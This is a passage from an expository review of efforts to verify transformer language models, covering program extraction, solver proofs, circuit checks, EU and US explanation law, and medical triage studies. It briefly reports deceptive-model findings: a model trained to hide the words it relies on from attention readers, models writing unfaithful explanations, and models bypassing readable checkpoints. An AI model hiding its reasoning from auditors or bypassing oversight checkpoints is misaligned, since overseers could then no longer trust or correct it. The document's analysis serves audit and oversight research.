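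Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended this approach to variables that hold ordinary numbers. In their Discrete Transformer, an attention head copies one number from one position without changing it, much as Kerce and Fox's frozen heads copy unchanged embeddings. Its feed-forward network, which is unreadable in the two-stream models, consists of small units that usually take two numbers and return one.

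To extract a program, the researchers test whether each head consistently attends a fixed distance back, or to the largest or smallest recent value. For each feed-forward unit, they search for a formula that fits its recorded inputs and outputs. In one task, the model has to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If a is the previous bit and b is the current one, the extracted code works out to roughly

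0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01

This gives 1.00 when the bits differ, 0.01 when both are 0 and −0.01 when both are 1, so rounding to the nearest integer always gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues simplify the formula to a + b − 2ab, which gives the right answer without rounding.

The extracted programs reportedly reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 tasks with integer answers. They scored 0.98 on balanced parentheses, 0.67 on a division task and only 0.02 on a physics task involving magnetism. The researchers excluded tasks whose rules their formulas couldn't express, so the success rate would probably be lower on a less favorable selection.

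The conversion is less certain than in Transformer Programs, where the code follows directly from the model's structure. A formula fitted to recorded data may differ from the model on other inputs. Some heads matched neither attention pattern, and the researchers treated them as noise after finding that these heads didn't affect the final programs.

### Proving claims about a program

Once there is a program, a computer can prove things about it that no amount of testing could establish. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, a small language designed to capture what transformers can compute. C-RASP programs work mainly by counting. For example, a program can recognize balanced brackets by counting the opening and closing brackets so far. It accepts the text if the totals are equal at the end and the closing brackets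 never outnumbered the opening ones. It rejects "[]][" because closing brackets outnumber opening ones after the third symbol.

The researchers translate these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has good verification tools. The tools can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, however long the texts are, so the researchers can safely replace a program with a shorter one. Finding and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds per benchmark.

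However, Jiang and colleagues find these programs by searching for ones that fit a set of examples, not by extracting them from trained models. They note that existing translations from transformers to programs apply only to idealized transformers. Proving such a program correct therefore doesn't show that any particular model is correct.

### A small proof about quotation marks

To prove something about a model itself, researchers have to translate its arithmetic into a form a solver can use. They give the solver these equations and the negation of the claim, and it searches for an input that satisfies both. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the claim is proved.

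Suppose a text consists of an opening quotation mark and two letters, each "a" or "b". A single attention head has to predict the matching closing mark. It gives a weight of 0.8 to the opening mark and 0.1 to each letter. The invented values are 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark, 2 for "a" and −5 for "b". The model outputs a double mark if the weighted sum is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

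| Opening mark | Letters | Weighted sum | Closing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | a, a | 1.2 | Double |
| Double | one of each | 0.5 | Double |
| Double | b, b | −0.2 | Single (wrong) |
| Single | a, a | −0.4 | Single |
| Single | one of each | −1.1 | Single |
| Single | b, b | −1.8 | Single |

Let q be the value of the opening mark, v and w the values of the letters, and s the weighted sum. The solver receives

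s = 0.8q + 0.1v + 0.1w, where q is 1 or −1, and v and w are each 2 or −5

It also receives the negation of the claim, that either q = 1 and s ≤ 0, or q = −1 and s ≥ 0. It returns the counterexample q = 1, v = −5, w = −5. A person reading the attention weights would see 0.8 on the opening mark every time and probably conclude that the head works.

Now suppose the head gives the opening mark a weight of 1 and the letters exactly 0. The sum is then always 1 or −1, so the claim is true. The proof doesn't require checking each text, and it would still work for longer texts and other letters.

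### Checking circuits in trained models

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* applies this approach to trained models. Its author, Neel Somani, starts by extracting a circuit, which means keeping some of the connections between a model's components and setting the contributions of all the others to zero. He then declares a finite set of inputs, called the domain, and the tokens to choose between. He checks four properties:

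- The circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every input in the domain.
- Changing irrelevant parts of the text doesn't change the choice.
- Removing any connection changes the choice for at least one input.
- Small changes to the final internal state don't change the choice.

A computer could check the first three by running the circuit on every input, with and without each connection. The fourth needs a mathematical argument because it covers infinitely many possible states. Suppose the right token's score exceeds the wrong one's by 1, and their output vectors differ in only two entries, by 3 and −2. If each entry of the final state changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most 5ε, so the right token still scores higher as long as ε is below 0.2.

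Somani's direct method encodes the neural circuit itself. He used a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, trained to choose the right closing quotation mark and the right type of closing bracket. Each task had 128 inputs. The quotation circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit had six, and both passed all four checks.

But when he retrained a model with the same design, the solver couldn't settle the fourth property for half the inputs in each task, though nobody found a wrong choice. The proof method couldn't handle a change of formula, and the model's normalization step uses different formulas in different ranges. A version without normalization passed.

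For circuits that are too hard to encode, the surrogate route trains a small, simpler network to imitate the circuit, then uses a solver to check a proposed program against the imitation. One program for tracking quotation marks agreed with all the examples used to fit it, but the solver found a counterexample with a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program chose a double closing mark, while the circuit and its imitation chose a single one. The program's answer looks more sensible, but it misdescribes what the circuit does. A program for counting brackets passed the check. Such a proof directly covers only the imitation, and extending it to the circuit requires checking that the two agree on the whole domain.

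### Building a model that can be verified

Somani first looked for existing circuits in a GPT-2-sized model with 144 attention heads and tested each on prompts he hadn't used to find it. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts. After a search with more data, another was right on 255 of 256. In the last round, a quotation circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 prompts. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it included every attention head in the model.

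A circuit that is right 99.6% of the time would count as a success in most interpretability research, but a single failure refutes a claim about every input. The results also show that simple tasks don't always have small circuits. Both tasks involve finding an opening symbol and choosing the matching one, yet the bracket circuit needed 340 connections to get every prompt right.

Somani therefore turned to what he calls verified distillation, which replaces part of the model with a program. He had already replaced softmax with a function that can produce weights of exactly zero and removed all 25 normalization steps. He then replaced two attention heads from the quotation circuit with programs that select positions by explicit rules.

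His first attempts to restore the model's accuracy by retraining all of it failed because the model learned to bypass the programs. It eventually chose the right mark on every prompt, even with both programs disabled. He then froze everything except the numbers that determine what the programs read and write. Disabling the programs removes the effect of those numbers, so training could no longer teach the model to bypass the programs.

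The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward network, from that network to one program, and from the program to the output. It passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts, half with each type of quotation mark, in about 67 seconds. Its choice of quotation mark stays the same if every entry of the final state changes by up to 0.01, and the smallest safe limit for any prompt was about 0.015. The full model's performance on ordinary text dropped only slightly, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 25.6.

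This is a real proof, but its scope is limited. It compares only the two quotation marks, so it doesn't show that the model would write either of them instead of some other token. It also uses exact fractions, while the running model rounds its numbers. The two sets of scores differed by only about one part in 100 million. The proof covers only the listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample among very short synthetic inputs outside that list.

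The proof also describes the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. The full model made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts, but it was still right on 1,256 with both programs disabled, because the original model already had a backup route. The circuit can make the choice on its own, but the full model usually doesn't need it.

### Comparing a model with a specification

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), tested whether a trained model follows a particular algorithm without replacing any of its parts. Their transformer has two layers and about 404,000 parameters, and adds 1 to binary numbers. The algorithm has three steps for each output digit:

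1. Look up the corresponding input digit.
2. Check whether every digit to its right is 1, in which case there is a carry.
3. Flip the digit if there is a carry.

For example, 011 becomes 100 because a carry reaches the first digit and flips it from 0 to 1. For 010, no carry reaches the first digit, so it stays 0. The researchers run the model on both numbers, then copy the part of the internal state that seems to represent the carry from the 011 run into the 010 run. With this carry, the algorithm would output 1 as the first digit for 010. If the model also writes 1, the swap counts as a match.

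They search for the right part of the state by training on 2,000 pairs of inputs to find the direction in which swaps match best. They then measure the share of matches on 1,000 new pairs. This alignment score would be about 0.5 by chance.

The scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 for all three steps, on numbers with 8 to 24 digits. Two controls suggest that the search can't match just any hypothesis. Replacing the flip with a different logical operation lowered that step's score to between 0.52 and 0.54, and an untrained model scored about 0.5 on every step. The steps were also where the researchers had predicted, with the input digit clearest after the first layer's attention, the carry after the first feed-forward network, and the output after the second.

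This is strong evidence that the model has learned something close to the algorithm, but an alignment score is not a proof. A score of 0.96 means about 40 of 1,000 swaps failed to match. The search may have found a slightly wrong direction, or the model may use another method on some inputs, and the score doesn't show which. The researchers use 0.95 as their pass mark because it is conventional in the field. With a pass mark of 0.99, only the digit lookup on 8-digit numbers would pass.

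Even a perfect score would leave most inputs untested, because Lu and colleagues sampled only 50,000 of the roughly 16.8 million 24-digit binary numbers for training and testing. But they test the intermediate steps of a model as it was trained, so their results are more informative than Somani's about what ordinary training produces.

They also found that a model may not mainly use the information that is easiest to read from its internal state. Simple classifiers identified each step's value from that state with at least 97% accuracy, but when the researchers swapped the state along the classifiers' directions, only 68% to 82% of the results matched the algorithm.

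### What an attention mask can guarantee

In the example with quotation marks, weights of only 0.1 on the letters were enough to cause a wrong answer. A weight that is small on one text may also be larger on the next. A hard attention mask sets a weight to exactly zero on every text, so even a very long value vector adds nothing to the attention output.

In the Go experiment from *Decodable but Not Faithful*, for example, the mask guarantees that changing the board can't change the claim if the vectors at the explanation's positions stay the same. This follows from the model's structure, so it can be known to hold for every board without testing.

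But the mask doesn't limit what those vectors contain. The same study trained models to read computer code, explain it and make claims about it, such as how its running time grows with the length of the input. In one version, a mask allowed the claims to attend only to the explanation. The claims were right about 80% of the time, yet none of the 20 explanations that the researchers reviewed was correct. Information about the code was apparently reaching the claims through the vectors, not the text. The mask did what it was designed to do, but it didn't make the explanations trustworthy. (The researchers reviewed this version with a decoder that garbled some of the text, so the explanations may have been somewhat better than they looked.)

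The study's main experiment is a clearer example of how information can be decodable without the explanation being faithful. The researchers trained the model so that a simple classifier could read 12 facts about the code from the internal states at the explanation's positions. The classifier averaged 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% without this training.

The explanations were fluent but described the wrong algorithms. For code that sorts a list, the model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In a version with three claims, about 18% of explanations gave the right running time, compared with 33% for guessing.

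Making the extra training signal 10,000 times stronger didn't help, because the signal affects the model's internal states but not its choice of words. The result shows that a model can represent the right answer internally while writing something false, so a classifier that reads the internal states can't verify the text. The researchers had deliberately trained this model on explanations that didn't match the code, so bad explanations were expected, and the result doesn't show how often ordinary models write unfaithful ones.

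### How far this is from a full language model

Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Their own tools can't settle every question either, because it is undecidable even whether a C-RASP program recognizes a trivial language.

What can be proved about a network depends on its type. According to Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), an algorithm can always settle questions about simple feed-forward networks if the questions are expressed in linear arithmetic. For recurrent networks, no algorithm can always determine whether a given network accepts at least one input. Bollig writes that researchers have addressed the verification of transformers "only sparingly".

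Undecidability doesn't rule out verifying a real language model, because it reads a limited number of tokens and uses numbers of limited precision. In principle, a computer could check every input, but there are too many possible texts to do this in practice for anything beyond toy models.

A proof can avoid listing the inputs, but it still has to account for the model's arithmetic. Attention multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and all of these quantities depend on the input. Solvers handle such products badly. Somani reports that these products made encoding the original circuits intractable at GPT-2 scale, so he replaced attention heads with programs. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. His method doesn't require encoding the frozen remainder of the model, so it might work on larger models, but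 he hasn't tested this.

Even a much faster solver would need a precise claim to check. It is easy to write a program that picks the correct quotation mark, but nobody can write one for most of what people ask a language model. Bollig makes a similar point about image classifiers. If we could write down exactly which pictures show a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognize one. Narrower properties are easier to specify, such as that small changes to a picture don't change the answer.

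For some problems, verifying the answer is more practical than verifying the model. The proof checker Lean checks a mathematical proof the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. An accepted proof establishes that the theorem is true without showing how the model found it. This is enough for mathematics, but few questions in medicine or law can be stated precisely enough to be checked this way.

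## What would verification require in medicine, credit and law?

Verifying how a model decides on loans or diagnoses would take a precise claim, a stated range of cases, and evidence that covers every path to the answer. A table of attention weights and vocabulary mixture coefficients describes only part of the computation in a single case. The main EU and US rules on explaining such decisions don't require a lender or hospital to read these numbers. A 2026 study of medical triage found that reading a model's internal states doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct its mistakes.

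### Seven requirements for a loan decision

Suppose a lender uses a language model to approve or refuse loans. The model has a frozen token stream and uses raw embeddings as values, so each head's mixture coefficients are exact. (Kerce and Fox leave high-stakes uses of their design to future work.) The model refuses an applicant from a neighborhood called Riverside. The lender says the reason was debt, but the applicant suspects it was the neighborhood.

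An auditor looks at the head that seems most relevant, at the position where the model decides. The head gives "debt" a weight of 0.55, "income" 0.30, "Riverside" 0.02 and other words 0.13. These weights are also the head's mixture coefficients, and they seem to support the lender. The table compares the weights with what verification would require.

| Requirement | In the loan case | What the weights and coefficients provide |
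|---|---|---|
| A precise claim | "Changing only the neighborhood never changes the decision" | A precise statement about what one head copied |
| A stated range of inputs | Every application the lender's form allows | One application |
| Coverage of every path to the output | All heads and feed-forward networks | What attention copied |
| Confirmation by intervention | Changing the neighborhood and running the model again | Nothing, because they only record one run |
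| Resistance to a model trained to look right | Evidence that a dishonest lender couldn't fake | Very little |
| The same model in testing and in use | Identical weights, software and instructions | Nothing |
| A reader who can use the result | An auditor or applicant who can act on it | Readable numbers, but potentially millions of them |

The decision could depend on the neighborhood even though "Riverside" has a weight of only 0.02. Here is an invented breakdown of the model's final score, where a positive total means refusal:

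| Contribution | Riverside | Hillcrest |
|---|---|---|
| Token stream and attention mixtures | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.30 (refuse) | −0.11 (approve) |

Replacing "Riverside" with "Hillcrest" barely changes the readable part, but the feed-forward networks amplify the difference and the applicant gets the loan. An auditor who reads every coefficient correctly could still wrongly side with the lender.

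Changing the neighborhood and running the model again would reveal the problem without access to the model's internal numbers. This test covers every path to the output because the whole model runs. Each swap checks only one application, but a lender could sometimes test every possible application. If the form has 50 neighborhoods, 100 income bands, 100 debt bands and 20 types of job, there are 10 million possible applications. At 1,000 per second, a computer could run them all in under three hours and verify the claim without interpreting anything.

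If the application form has a free-text box, the lender can't test every possible application and would need a proof instead. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* offers proofs for small circuits but explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

Even a verified claim may be too narrow. The model could ignore the neighborhood name "Riverside" and still penalize people who work for a company based there. So people have to decide which claims matter before verifying them.

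Attention weights are even less useful if the lender is dishonest, since a lender could train a model to hide its use of certain words from anyone reading its attention, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Exhaustive testing is harder to fool, but the lender could submit one model for testing and use another. To prevent this, the auditor can record a cryptographic hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if any of the model's parameters change, and compare it with the hash of the model in use. The check should also cover the software and the instructions the model receives, since the same model can make different decisions with a different prompt.

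In at least one medical case, researchers have confirmed a reading of a model's internal states by intervening on them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a model that had to suggest what to ask a patient who might have preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It suggested asking about visual disturbances, a symptom of the condition. After researchers intervened on its internal features, its first choice became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts. The paper concludes that such evidence can justify "local" trust, for one type of diagnosis in one type of case. A hospital would need similar evidence for the whole range of patients it treats.

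### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness and helping judges apply the law, while Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main duties to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I.

Two of the postponed articles concern what people using a system can understand. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a lender. To interpret a credit score, a loan officer might need to know that 620 corresponds to an 8% risk of default, but not which words each attention head copied.

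Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. Reading internal numbers could help, but the article doesn't require it.

Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, people affected by a decision have a separate right to ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III systems but not those that are high-risk only under Annex I, so a refused borrower could use it, but a patient misdiagnosed by a medical device might not be able to.

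It is unclear when this right takes effect in practice. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date may not have changed. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and without them it is hard to say which systems the right covers.

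EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, where a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data.

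The court said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process would not be enough. Thousands of attention weights would probably not be enough either. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

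In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons for a refusal. As of 2025, Regulation B, which implements the act, required lenders to give the principal reasons and didn't let them just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the act itself.

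None of these rules requires a lender to inspect a model's internals. The AI Act comes closest by letting regulators request a high-risk system's source code, but only if access is necessary and other tests and documents have proved insufficient.

A lender can often find the reasons for a refusal by changing the inputs. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with monthly debt payments of $900 but approves the same application with payments of $700. The lender can then tell the applicant that payments of $700 would have led to approval. A weight of 0.55 on "debt" can't support that statement, because it doesn't show whether debt counted for or against the applicant, or how much less debt would have been enough.

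The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That standard is useful for one person's case, but it differs from verification because a statement about an applicant's debt could be true even if the model discriminates against other applicants.

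### Do explanations help the people who see them?

Heat maps often do little to help people judge when a model is right. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people with no background in the field and randomly assigned them to nine groups. All the groups saw an image classifier identify birds. Five groups also saw heat maps of the important parts of each picture, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The participants then predicted which pictures the classifier would get right.

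The groups with heat maps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Two of the other methods worked significantly better. One identified concepts that mattered to the classifier, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other showed how a picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. On a usefulness scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

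Akula and Zhu also showed people the predictions of three classifiers of different quality. All three had classified each of these pictures correctly, so participants had to judge them by their explanations. People with heat maps were no better at recognizing the more reliable classifiers than people without explanations.

The study shows that an explanation can highlight the important parts of an input without helping people predict a model's mistakes. But its title overstates its evidence. The classifier was not a transformer, and the paper uses "attention" to mean any heat map over an image, including maps from gradient and occlusion methods. The results therefore don't show how well people would use a language model's attention weights.

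A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions, and by 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hospitals would most need explanations when a model is bad, but the heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from the biased model.

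### Reading a hazard without correcting it

Human oversight also requires that people can act on what they find. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether information from inside a model could help correct its mistakes in triage, or recognizing which patients need urgent help. Physicians had labeled 144 of the study's 400 cases as hazards, such as drug interactions, overdoses and emergencies in pregnancy.

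In its written answers, Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states ranked a random hazard above a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues describe the 53-point difference as a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

That number exaggerates the gap because it comes from subtracting the share of hazards found from a measure of ranking. The researchers also used a keyword search to detect hazards in the model's answers, and refining the search raised the share found from 45% to 73%. The classifier's high score may be partly due to how the cases were selected. One physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those are hazards, compared with only 12 of the other 200, which are real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would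 rank a hazard above a harmless case about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Some gap probably remains, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers then tried several ways to correct the missed hazards. The table shows the best result for each main method on Qwen, along with the result for a method that uses named concepts on another model, Steerling-8B.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
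|---|---|---|
| Changing named medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing one internal state toward those of detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing along a similar direction in a later layer | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last method corrected 24% of the missed hazards, but only at ten times the standard strength. At standard strength, it corrected five misses and caused the model to miss five hazards it had caught before. The researchers also calculated the direction from the same cases they used to test it, so the method might do worse on new patients. These figures cover only hazards, so they don't show how many harmless cases would become false alarms.

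Steerling-8B is the most relevant model to symbolic constraints, because its developers built it to compute with 33,732 named medical concepts. A person can change a concept's value and observe the effect. Suppressing random concepts made the model detect 26 hazards it had missed and miss 29 it had detected, so choosing the relevant concepts gave no clear advantage. Almost all the concept values were close to zero, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contributed very little to the computation. A person could read the concepts' names correctly without learning much about why the model missed a hazard.

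Reading Qwen's internal states as vocabulary words would not have revealed the hazards either. The researchers used the logit lens to look for words such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance". Even in the cases the model flagged, these words ranked 13,380th on average in the last layer, out of about 152,000 tokens. This is not very surprising, because the researchers applied the lens at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply, and a reply that recommends an ambulance doesn't usually start with that word.

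The sparse autoencoder identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on any detection. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The features may also have described the model poorly, since the researchers trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases.

The classifier could still be useful as an alarm. A hospital could have a person review every case where the classifier detects a hazard that the model's answer doesn't mention, instead of trying to correct the model. The hospital would first have to show that the alarm works on new patients. Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that a transparent design is enough.

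### Should the whole model be readable?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand throughout, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterward. A loan scorecard, for example, might add 40 points for a steady income, subtract 30 for high debt and subtract 25 for a recent default, then approve everyone with at least zero points. An applicant with all three would score −15 and be refused. Without the high debt, the same applicant would score 15 and get the loan.

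There are only eight possible combinations, so anyone can check them all. The neighborhood isn't an input, so changing it can't change the decision. The scorecard therefore meets almost all the requirements in the loan case, although the auditor still has to check that the lender uses it. Readable rules can still be unfair, but people who dispute them can see what they are.

The main objection is that a scorecard can't process the text of a medical history or a contract. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, also argues that making a language model readable throughout would severely limit it. Language models represent far more concepts than their vectors have entries by giving the concepts directions nearly at right angles to one another. If each direction had to stand for just one concept, Yang argues, the number of concepts would grow only in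 proportion to the number of entries instead of exponentially. This is a reason not to demand full readability from a language model, but it doesn't justify using one for a loan decision that depends on a few numbers.

### Readable checkpoints inside the model

Yang proposes that most of a model can remain unreadable as long as its computation passes through several readable checkpoints. People must be able to understand a checkpoint without a separate interpretation tool, and changing its value must affect the rest of the computation. In one example, the checkpoint is the refund amount in a system that handles a customer's refund request, so a person or program can catch an excessive refund before the system pays it.

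Yang argues that weaker requirements aren't enough. Written reasoning may not match the computation that produced it, and people can read a step only after the model has generated it. A single checkpoint shows only one stage, so it can't show which earlier step caused a mistake.

However, a checkpoint is reliable only if the model can't bypass it. In the refund example, the payment software would have to accept the amount only from the checkpoint. Kerce and Fox's attention mixtures nearly meet Yang's definition, since they have named contents and changing them can affect the output. But the model can bypass them through its feed-forward networks. The experiments in *Decodable but Not Faithful* suggest that adding attention masks wouldn't fully solve this.

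The proposal also has no experimental results yet. NLProlog, an existing system that Yang offers as a template, shows its proof steps but uses an opaque neural calculation to match the terms within each step. Yang acknowledges that nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for everything a language model does. The Cyc project began trying to write one by hand in the 1980s.

### Checking the inference outside the model

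A third option is to have the model read the text and ordinary software draw the conclusion. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model translates a document into facts and rules. The system checks whether the source supports them, and a program then derives the answer. In some versions, the model translates each question twice, and the system gives no answer if the results disagree.

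The model can only submit certain kinds of facts. For example, it can submit that an applicant's income is $3,000 a month, but not that the applicant does not qualify, because that conclusion has to come from a rule. This closes the gap that feed-forward networks leave in the two-stream models, because the program is the only route from the facts to a checked answer. A person can also follow each step without knowing how the language model works.

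The weak point is the translation. Suppose a pay slip shows $3,000 every two weeks, which is $6,500 a month, but the model records a monthly income of $3,000. If the lender requires $4,000 a month, the program will correctly derive a refusal from a false fact. Li and colleagues say their guarantee covers only whether an answer follows from the accepted facts and rules. The source check has to catch any mismatch between those and the document, but in some tests that check is another call to a language model, which may misread the text in the same way.

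In their results on ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts, two translations by a DeepSeek model agreed on 252 wrong answers, so comparing the translations couldn't catch those errors. Checking the sources again caught 63 of them but also withheld 51 correct answers. The other 189 wrong answers got through.

On a harder legal test with 240 questions, the system answered 233 and got all of them right. Its accuracy was 97.1% with the unanswered questions counted as errors, compared with 87.9% for the best ordinary method. But a simpler version, with one translation and no extra checks, scored 98.8%, so most of the improvement came from having a program do the reasoning. The benefit also depended on the language model. With two of the five models tested, the system scored 7.9 percentage points lower than the best ordinary method using the same model.

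In medicine, the system has to decline many questions to be reliable. On a benchmark of medical calculations, the DeepSeek version answered two thirds of the questions and got 95.2% of those right. When Li and colleagues let the model answer the remaining questions without the checks, overall accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 85.5% for the same model working from reference material alone. But the unchecked answers were right only about 80% of the time, so a clinician would need to know whether an answer had been checked.
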